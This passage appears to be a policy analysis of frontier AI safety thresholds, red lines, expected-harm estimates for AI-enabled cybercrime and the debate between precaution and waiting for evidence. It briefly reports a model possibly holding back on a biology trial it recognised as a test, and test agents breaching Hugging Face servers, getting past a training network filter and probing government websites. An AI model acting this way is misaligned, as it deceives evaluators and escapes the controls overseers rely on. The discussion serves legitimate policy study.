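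Such thresholds became an international expectation in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. They agreed to specify when a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. Most of the resulting company policies contain if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated capability or warning sign appears. For example, a company might promise to protect its model better against theft if the model can automate a cyberattack.

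The companies chose their own thresholds and worded them differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, for instance if few attackers could get access to it. Anthropic had not finished its cyber threshold when it dropped the category in February 2026.

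In April 2026 these differences affected two models. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI treated the model as High and introduced the safeguards its policy required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still choose to take precautions, but outsiders couldn't use the policy to check whether it had taken the right ones.

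Vague wording can also make a threshold unusable. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic admitted in the same month that its threshold for novel biological weapons, "significant help" to an expert team, described Opus 4.7 and many models already available if read literally. Anthropic did not consider that reading relevant to the risks it was worried about and signalled that it would probably revise the wording. The company may have been right about the risk, but an outside auditor has very little to check against when the company has to read its own threshold non-literally.

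Kasirzadeh treats these policies as measurement models, a social science term for methods of estimating something that can't be observed directly. The policies use test results to estimate catastrophic risk. A good measurement is valid (it reflects the right thing) and reliable (different assessors would get the same result), and the policies have problems with both. A company might test each of its models separately and find every one acceptable, even though an attacker could combine several to do something none could do alone. And because companies give little justification for their severity thresholds, one that wanted looser rules could argue for a threshold with a higher death toll.

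Stelling and colleagues scored company policies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A policy that combined the best practice from every company would have scored 54%.

The standard is demanding, because the older industries that inspired the criteria have had decades to develop their practices. SaferAI, the organisation behind the scores, also promotes the quantitative risk modelling that many of the criteria reward. The 54% result is more persuasive, because it shows that companies could do considerably better just by copying one another.

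### The expected-harm method

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold that outsiders can check. For misuse, they propose expressing every company's threshold in terms of expected harm, using a method adapted from SaferAI's work.

The first step is to choose scenarios by specifying the attacker, the target and the method, such as a criminal gang that attacks a large company with ransomware. The second is to estimate the annual harm each scenario would cause without AI, by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the success rate and the loss per success. If an attack has several necessary stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the previous ones. If an attacker can get in by more than one route, such as phishing or a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance for any one alone.

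In the third step, the analyst estimates the same quantities assuming AI is available. AI might increase the number of attempts, their success rate or the damage. The added harm is the difference between this estimate and the one from the second step. To estimate the success rate, the analyst needs an indicator, usually a test score. A useful indicator covers the relevant abilities, has been checked by independent testers, and is hard enough that the best models don't already get full marks.

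Finally, the analyst adds up the scenarios, adjusts for who can use the model, and compares the total with a limit. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference point, which they take from California's law.

### A worked example

They apply the method to a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview, available to the public through an ordinary paid service. They start with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack. The table combines the four most sophisticated kinds into one row.

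| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Loss per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
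| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four more sophisticated kinds | About 3,300 | 2–5% | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

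In the row for ransomware against large firms, 10% of 50,000 is 5,000 extra attempts. The model completed the simulated attack six times out of ten, so Anterola and colleagues assume that 60% of those attempts succeed. That makes 3,000 successful attacks at $4 million each, or $12 billion.

The total is 68 times the $1 billion reference. To bring it below the reference, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have through the public service. The estimate falls to $320 million if the developer serves only vetted customers, and rises to about $136 billion if anyone can download the model. Anterola and colleagues chose the adjustments for access themselves, and they treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check.

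### The extra attempts

The percentages in the column of extra attempts are the weakest assumption. Nobody measured how much additional phishing a model like this would cause, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the percentages to illustrate the method.

The choice matters because most of the estimated harm comes from simple, common attacks. The first four rows contribute $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total, and none of them uses the result from the simulated network. If a model failed that test every time and the other figures stayed the same, its estimated harm would still be about $49.9 billion. That is only $18 billion less than if it succeeded six times in ten, even though the test is supposed to be the main indicator of danger.

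The model's estimated harm stays above $1 billion even if the assumed 20% increase in phishing attempts is much too high. The estimate would fall below $1 billion only if the increase were 68 times smaller, or about 0.3%. With a tenth as many extra attempts and the lowest estimate of existing cybercrime, it would still be about $1.4 billion.

But this robustness comes mostly from the low limit. Cybercrime already costs so much that $1 billion is only 0.2% of the total. Suppose a free translation service made fraudulent emails more fluent and increased phishing attempts by 2%, with the usual success rate of 10%. By the same arithmetic, the service would add $1.6 billion in annual harm, but few people would call it a catastrophic risk. California's figure also applies to a single incident, whereas this total includes millions of small frauds over a year. Anterola and colleagues point out the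 mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference, but a regulator who adopted it as a limit would restrict many ordinary tools.

The estimate may be too high because it leaves out defenders' use of AI. If better defences removed three quarters of the harm in the first four rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. But the calculation also applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, which assumes that existing criminals would not use the model. If they did, and their success rate against large firms also rose from 50% to 60%, ransomware against those firms would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

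The 60% is also uncertain, because with only ten attempts, the true rate on the simulated network could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply estimates for each stage of a similar attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh as high. They don't resolve the discrepancy.

More mature industries have better data for estimating risk. In 1975 American regulators published a study of nuclear reactors that broke a meltdown into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which they can't yet do for general-purpose AI. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is.

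### Thresholds that avoid the dollar estimate

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on a test result rather than on the $67.9 billion. They suggest that a developer should strengthen its safeguards once its model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026, so the first success seems to mark a real change.

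The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the matter. But with the type of interval chosen, a single success is always enough. One success in ten puts the lower end at about 0.25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 2% would have an 18% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Requiring the lower end to be at least, say, 5% would solve this problem, but someone would have to justify that figure.

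The proposal sets no numerical threshold for biological weapons because nobody has observed enough attacks to check any part of the calculation. A company would cross the threshold for automated research if AI made its models improve at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

They test this on Mythos Preview with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Anthropic's score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, which was not enough to cross the threshold. It did exceed the doubling in Anthropic's own policy, but that policy applies to a full year of progress and requires AI to be a plausible cause. A common minimum that is less demanding than companies' existing policies is easier for all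 of them to accept, but it adds little to the stricter policies.

### Red lines

A red line forbids a capability or conduct regardless of how much harm it is estimated to cause. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. An inspector who finds a stockpile of nerve gas doesn't need to calculate how many people it might kill. This is a considerable advantage for AI, where estimates of harm are so uncertain, because a company can't avoid the rule by producing a lower estimate.

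The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines with strong enforcement. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* divides the proposals into limits on using AI for purposes such as controlling lethal weapons or impersonating a human, and limits on how AI systems behave.

Even a simple prohibition needs a careful definition. A ban on impersonation should presumably cover a scammer who clones a woman's voice to ask her parents for money. It probably shouldn't cover a patient who has lost her voice and uses a clone of it to speak. A customer service chatbot called "Emma" is somewhere in between. A drafter could separate these cases by asking whether the system deceives people into thinking they are talking to a human, but the answer could still be unclear if the chatbot's first message discloses in small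 print that it is a machine.

Red lines on conduct and on capability also have different drawbacks. If a rule forbids an AI system from copying itself to another company's servers, officials can look for copies, but by the time they find one, the violation may be hard to undo. A rule against building a system that could copy itself lets officials act earlier. They don't have to estimate the harm such a system would cause, but they do need a test to determine whether a system could copy itself.

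### Defining "superintelligence"

The most ambitious American red line, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency writes rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could lead to 20 years in prison and that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

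The bill's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still used this definition in mid-September. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

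The difference could determine whether the ban applies to products already in use. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced the proposal on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president said that Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work. If he was right, Astra might well have met the first definition, but it would meet the second only if it were better than people in most domains.

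Neither version explains which people to compare the system with. A model might write better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than a good lawyer. "Most domains" also depends on how someone divides up human knowledge. A model that excels at everything in medicine except surgery planning might pass or fail if medicine counts as one domain, but it could gain dozens of domains if each specialty counts separately. American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what is illegal, so this vagueness is a serious problem for a law with prison sentences.

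A second part of the definition covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This is much closer to the harm the bill's supporters fear, and a system could meet it without being good at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry or interpreting tax law. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer it from narrower tests of hacking, persuasion and planning, and would lose accuracy as they do with any other chain of proxies.

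Common Dreams reports that President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. A federal document could therefore call a spam filter "super intelligence", which is nearly the same term the bill would use for systems that people could go to prison for building.

Casar also pointed to the bill's prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. That is a more workable red line, because officials and courts already have some experience deciding what a biological weapon is. Vaccine research would still raise hard cases, but nobody would first have to decide whether the model was smarter than a human.

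### When the tests stop working

The organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above that length. Anterola and colleagues explain that the best models can now do all but a few of the tasks.

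A test that has become too easy can still show that a model is very capable, but not that it falls below some higher threshold. If a law required extra safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, regulators could not use METR's tasks to distinguish a model at 20 hours from one at 60. Other tests have also become too easy. Models score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and have reached the top of a set of biological threat questions that developers used to rely on. Harder tests help for a while, but a 40-hour task takes a skilled person a working week, so establishing the human baseline is slow and expensive.

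A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's expert trials on biology gave a ratio of 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2, and then found Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Perhaps the newer model was less helpful, or the difference arose by chance in small samples. Anterola and colleagues also suggest that it may have recognised the trial and held back. Because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Limited testing also makes a low score less reassuring, since a model that fails with a small budget might succeed with a larger one.

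Kasirzadeh also points out that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, depends on the testers' skill and imagination. They can't try every possible request, and real attackers may think of ones the testers missed. Kasirzadeh suggests a larger safety margin, so that a model gets stronger safeguards before its results reach the level of concern. This protects against modest errors, but if the test can no longer measure the best models, nobody can tell how large the margin is.

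Forecasts can't reliably fill the gap, because they have been wrong in both directions. AI passed the virology troubleshooting test years before most of the forecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected, while far fewer novices succeeded in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues had planned for. A regulator relying on both the survey and the trial's planning assumptions would have prepared too late for the test result and overestimated what novices can do, with or without AI.

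## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is in

Lawmakers face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. If they wait for reliable tests and forecasts, they may act too late for a rule to help, but if they act early, their rules may not work. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warned that early measures might turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition warned that they might be "ineffective or even harmful". This is more serious than wasting money on an unnecessary rule, because a harmful rule could increase the danger, for instance by keeping hospitals from using AI to find flaws in their own software.

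The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A legislature that waits for conclusive evidence before it starts drafting will be years late.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety rule would cost $2 billion a year and halve the yearly chance, p, of an AI catastrophe that causes $1 trillion in losses, and that experts' estimates of p range from 0.1% to 5%. The rule would prevent an expected loss of p × $500 billion a year, so it would break even when p is 0.4%.

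| | If p is 0.1% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost with the rule | $2.5 billion | $27 billion |
| Expected yearly cost without it | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Cost of making the wrong choice | $1.5 billion | $23 billion |

The usual method is to calculate expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability. If one of the two extreme estimates is correct, the rule is worth adopting as long as the higher one has more than about a 6% chance of being correct.

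The result depends on how people combine the experts' estimates. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 5%, the average is 0.59%, which is enough to justify the rule. The median is still 0.1%, which is too low, because the one high estimate doesn't affect it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, reject such calculations for AI catastrophes. They argue that no similar past events or precise models exist to base a probability on, so estimates are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of each policy are also uncertain, and sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, also find AI rules particularly hard to assess when costs and benefits are very uncertain and the risk could be close to existential.

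**Minimax regret** needs no probabilities for the experts' estimates. It picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best available one. The maximum regret is $1.5 billion for adopting the rule and $23 billion for rejecting it, so the method favours adoption.

But only the most extreme estimates count, so someone who can choose the panel can largely choose the result. If the most pessimistic expert said 0.6% instead of 5%, the maximum regret from rejecting the rule would fall to $1 billion, and the method would favour doing nothing. If instead a new expert joined and said 50%, the method would support paying up to about $125 billion a year for the same rule, compared with about $13 billion with the original panel. All the other experts could agree on 0.2% without changing either answer.

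The answer also depends on whether people measure regret by expected losses, as in the table, or by actual outcomes. If they use actual outcomes, the regret from rejecting a rule that would have prevented the catastrophe is nearly $1 trillion. The method would then support spending up to $500 billion a year on the rule, even if p were one in a billion.

**The precautionary principle.** The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment, contains one of several versions of this principle. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But it doesn't establish whether a $2 billion rule is cost-effective, which still depends on p.

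A stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The rule in the example would not meet this standard, because p could still be 2.5% with the rule in force, so a ban would be more likely to meet it. If a ban cost $100 billion a year in lost benefits, that would be twice the expected losses it prevented, even at the highest estimate of p.

Some people take precaution to mean choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Oddly, that would mean rejecting the rule here, because the worst case is a $1 trillion loss with or without it, and the rule costs society another $2 billion.

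All these calculations assume that the rule halves p, and the size of that reduction may be the least certain number in them. If the rule reduced p by only a twentieth, the break-even point would rise to 4%, and minimax regret would favour rejecting the rule.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Suppose a one-year study could reveal which of the two estimates is correct. If legislators can easily repeal the rule, they can adopt it during the study and risk only $1.5 billion, so the 6% test still applies. If the rule would stay in force for ten years, a mistake would cost $15 billion, while waiting for the study would cost an expected $23 billion if the danger is real. Acting at once then makes sense only if the higher estimate has more than about a 39% chance of being correct. Legislators therefore need much less evidence to justify a rule that expires unless renewed than to justify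 a permanent one.

Irreversible harm instead lowers the break-even point. If the catastrophe cost $1 trillion every year for 20 years rather than once, the break-even point would fall to 0.02%, ignoring any discount for later losses. Even the most optimistic expert's estimate would then justify the rule.

Waiting is valuable only if it produces evidence. In early 2025, astronomers estimated about a 2% chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same kind of uncertainty in catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues the wrong goals, because research could still show the true risk is zero. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to help much because the uncertainty is about how events will unfold.

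AI models keep changing, unlike the asteroid, so a government that waits a year for a study like the laboratory trial with novices may mostly learn how dangerous last year's models were.

### The case for precaution

A technology with a good safety record may still carry a rare danger that goes unnoticed until it is too late. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. That record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

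Companies also lack the right incentives. Bengio and colleagues explain that many harms from AI fall on third parties, while a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Older industries whose failures can kill people often have to meet numerical reliability standards, and arguably AI developers should too.

One objection to requiring proof that a model is safe is that computer scientists can't yet provide robust, quantifiable assurance that it will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. The requirement would therefore currently amount to a ban on new frontier models, and its supporters would have to justify the losses that ban would cause.

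Kapoor and Narayanan make the main reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification when a rule restricts people who make a tool instead of those who misuse it, or when officials bypass the normal legislative process. Their main example is encryption software, which the US government restricted for export because criminals could use it. The government also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

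They also doubt that restrictions on AI would last. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but the techniques for building AI models are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Governments would have to keep extending their controls to maintain the same effect.

The encryption case shows that fear of misuse can lead to bad rules, but the history of the ozone layer supports acting early. Casper and colleagues cite it as a case in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look for it.

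People also use the word "precautionary" for much milder rules. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the think tank AEI, applies it to the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI because both required developers to manage risks actively. By that standard, California's SB 53 is precautionary too, although it doesn't let the state block a model.

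### The case for evidence first

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), 17 researchers argued that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policies only if the risks meet a high standard of evidence. Governor Newsom used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

The best argument for this position is that early rules can target the wrong problem and are hard to remove. Legislators who designed a law around the virology test, for example, would probably have overestimated how much o3 helped novices. Regulators also have few qualified staff, and working on an imaginary threat leaves them less time for real ones.

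Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of evidence can become a reason for delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while the harm continued. They also argue that the available evidence on AI is biased, partly because developers choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

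Funding is another source of bias. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that future AI rules might affect, and the article didn't disclose those ties. The article was later updated with a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations.

The tobacco comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is insincere or mistaken. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who demands evidence as part of one camp. Their stronger point is the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require developers to document and report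 what they find.

The 17 researchers could accept much of this, because a reporting duty isn't "highly committal". Newsom's record also fits the distinction, since he vetoed the substantive limits in SB 1047 and then signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who cite a lack of evidence as a reason to oppose rules that would produce that evidence.

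### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put most of their effort into resilience, which means preparing so that shocks do less damage. In the worked example, this would reduce the $1 trillion loss but leave p unchanged. If better preparation cut the loss to $250 billion, the original rule would break even only when p reached 1.6%.

The argument for resilience is that it works no matter where an attack comes from. When computer worms spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at installing updates. Nobody restricted access to computers. Software that finds flaws on a scale no human could match has been freely available for years and has been used mainly for defense. Similarly, screening orders for synthetic DNA would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used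 AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe many such measures as "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops. But they concede that some others involve a trade-off. Encouraging open models, for example, would spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

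The main reply is that resilience requires time to prepare and a society that can recover, which extinction would rule out. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and predicts a profound jump in capabilities. If that is right, there may be little time to strengthen hospitals and power grids between the first warning and the worst attack.

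The Hugging Face breach weakens one of their arguments. They expect a system to prove reliable in less important settings before anyone gives it access to consequential ones. The agents in July were still in testing, and nobody gave them access to Hugging Face's servers. But the damage was limited and Hugging Face cut the agents off, which is roughly what resilience is supposed to achieve.

Resilience is also difficult in practice because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this, and they suspect that restricting a few companies looks attractive partly because it is much easier.

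### When nobody can list the outcomes

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (AEI, 2024), Howell argues that risk management is the wrong tool for generative AI because it requires someone to identify possible outcomes in advance, while these systems adapt continually and operate within human societies that are also complex. Rules based on risk management can't prevent a harm that nobody could have foreseen. Howell considers some harm inevitable as people learn about the technology, and prefers rules for specific uses, along with insurance and other ways to compensate victims.

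Howell is right that a list of known risks can create false confidence. According to AEI's *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors and What Should They Watch*, the EU's rules mention uncertainty only in the legal sense and, like the 2023 US order, assume that developers already have a clear idea of the risks. A company could document how it manages every risk on its list and still miss a more important one.

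But the harms that most catastrophic-risk laws cover aren't unknowable in this sense. Nobody knows how likely an engineered pandemic is, but people know roughly what one would look like and can screen DNA orders. Risk management can still reduce a danger that people can describe but can't quantify.

Insurance is also hard to price without knowing p, the same number the regulator is missing. In the worked example, a fair premium for full coverage would be $1 billion a year if p is 0.1% and $50 billion if it is 5%. A $1 trillion claim would probably bankrupt the insurer anyway, and compensation can't help the people who died. Bengio and colleagues point out that even for smaller harms, victims may struggle to trace the cause when a developer, an application builder and a user all played a part.

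Insurance could still be useful for harms that companies can afford to pay for. An insurer that expects to lose money on careless developers has a good reason to inspect them.

Fry starts from a similar premise, that the chances of some AI harms can't be calculated, but suggests more responsive regulation that uses several instruments instead of relying mainly on compensation. So accepting deep uncertainty about outcomes doesn't require accepting lighter rules.

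### If-then commitments as a compromise

An if-then commitment lets people who disagree about the danger agree on what would change their minds. Those who want evidence first avoid restrictions until a warning sign appears, and those who favour precaution don't have to start the argument again when it does.

Suppose the rule in the worked example takes effect only after a warning sign, which would appear in time in 80% of cases if p is 5%, but also in 10% of cases if p is 0.1%. The expected cost of mistakes is then $4.6 billion a year if p is 5% and $0.15 billion if p is 0.1%. This conditional rule has the best expected value if the chance that the higher estimate is correct is between about 1% and 23%. Above that, adopting the rule immediately is better. Immediate adoption is also better under minimax regret, because its maximum regret is $1.5 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for the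 conditional rule.

This compromise depends on a clear warning arriving early enough and on someone keeping the promise. Anthropic's experience is a good test of both. Its first policy, in September 2023, promised stricter safeguards if its models reached certain capability levels. Until February 2026, the company was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) reports that its policy partly worked. The policy pushed the company to build better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated these filters in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

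The warning signs were less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models came close to some thresholds, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway. It could do this by itself, but the same ambiguous results did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.

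### Anthropic's changed pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its unconditional commitment with separate lists of what it plans to do on its own and what it recommends for the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

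The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development or deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, a category tied to the policy's threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It would then have to match those measures.

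The reason for the change is plausible. A company that pauses alone might reduce the total risk by a twentieth instead of a half, which raised the break-even point to 4% in the worked example. One company may also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later models. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that protecting models against the most capable state attackers is currently not possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

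But every developer can make the same argument. If several companies are only months apart, none has a clear lead, and none may have strong evidence about the others' safety measures. All of them could continue while sincerely believing that it would be better if everyone stopped. The new pledge would be easiest to keep when a company has the least to lose by pausing, and might not apply in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

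Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this isn't a commitment that outsiders can check. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" much more narrowly than California does, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people would just exceed California's threshold but might not count as a catastrophe under the policy.

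### The pauses of 2026

Developers paused some of their work in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company halted some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

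OpenAI paused training again in September. The Associated Press connected the pause to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent that got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the competitive argument, since two leading developers stopped valuable work without a general agreement. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year, or stop while a rival was about to overtake it. The August pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work.

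They also mostly followed incidents, although the main purpose of an if-then commitment is to act before one. OpenAI's framework does include a trigger based on capability. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI must stop developing a model at the "Critical" level until its safeguards meet a matching standard. OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September and began releasing it the same month, so the effect of the promise depended on OpenAI's own judgement that the safeguards were good enough.

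### Measures that most sides can accept

Incident reporting is the clearest example of a measure that people with different views can support. It gives earlier warning to those who favor precaution and provides data to those who want more evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor include it, along with whistleblower protection, among the measures that would help however AI develops. It would also support Howell's preferred remedies, because insurers and courts need records of what went wrong.

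The worked example helps explain why people who disagree about p can still agree that it is worth paying to find out. Suppose the two estimates of p are equally likely and a reporting system costs $50 million a year. If the $2 billion rule is already in force, legislators who learned that p is only 0.1% could repeal it and save $1.5 billion a year. The reporting system would then be worth its cost if it had about a 7% chance of settling which estimate is right. If there is no rule yet, even a 0.5% chance would be enough, because the loss from wrongly doing nothing is much larger.

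Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments and documented shutdown procedures. In February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions and found that only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents. California and New York have since adopted their own.

Voluntary reporting may not be enough, because lawyers sometimes advise companies against writing down dangers. An engineer's worried email can become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company that investigates its own failures may be worse off than one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to keep records.

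Some companies worry that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were needed. That is a good answer to someone who wants policy to follow evidence, but it won't reassure a company that expects officials to overreact to a single alarming report.

People can also support incident reporting without agreeing on which incidents count. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code, and says OpenAI did not report it. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is so unclear.

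## Who may revise the definition, and when the state may step in

If a reporting duty turns out to be unclear, or a list of harms omits one that has become serious, somebody has to change the text. The laws and bills differ on who can do that, how quickly, and which parts of the definition they can change.

### Six ways to change a definition

A legislature can change anything by passing a new law, and voters can hold it responsible for the result, but legislating is usually the slowest method. California took a year to go from vetoing SB 1047 to enacting SB 53. Congress can start quickly. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to formal introduction in seven weeks, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

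Each stage of legislation also gives opponents a chance to stop it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House objected.

Agency rulemaking is faster. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and would review them at least once a year. The agency would have to publish a proposal and consider comments, so companies would get some warning. But unelected officials would make the decision, and the next administration could reverse it.

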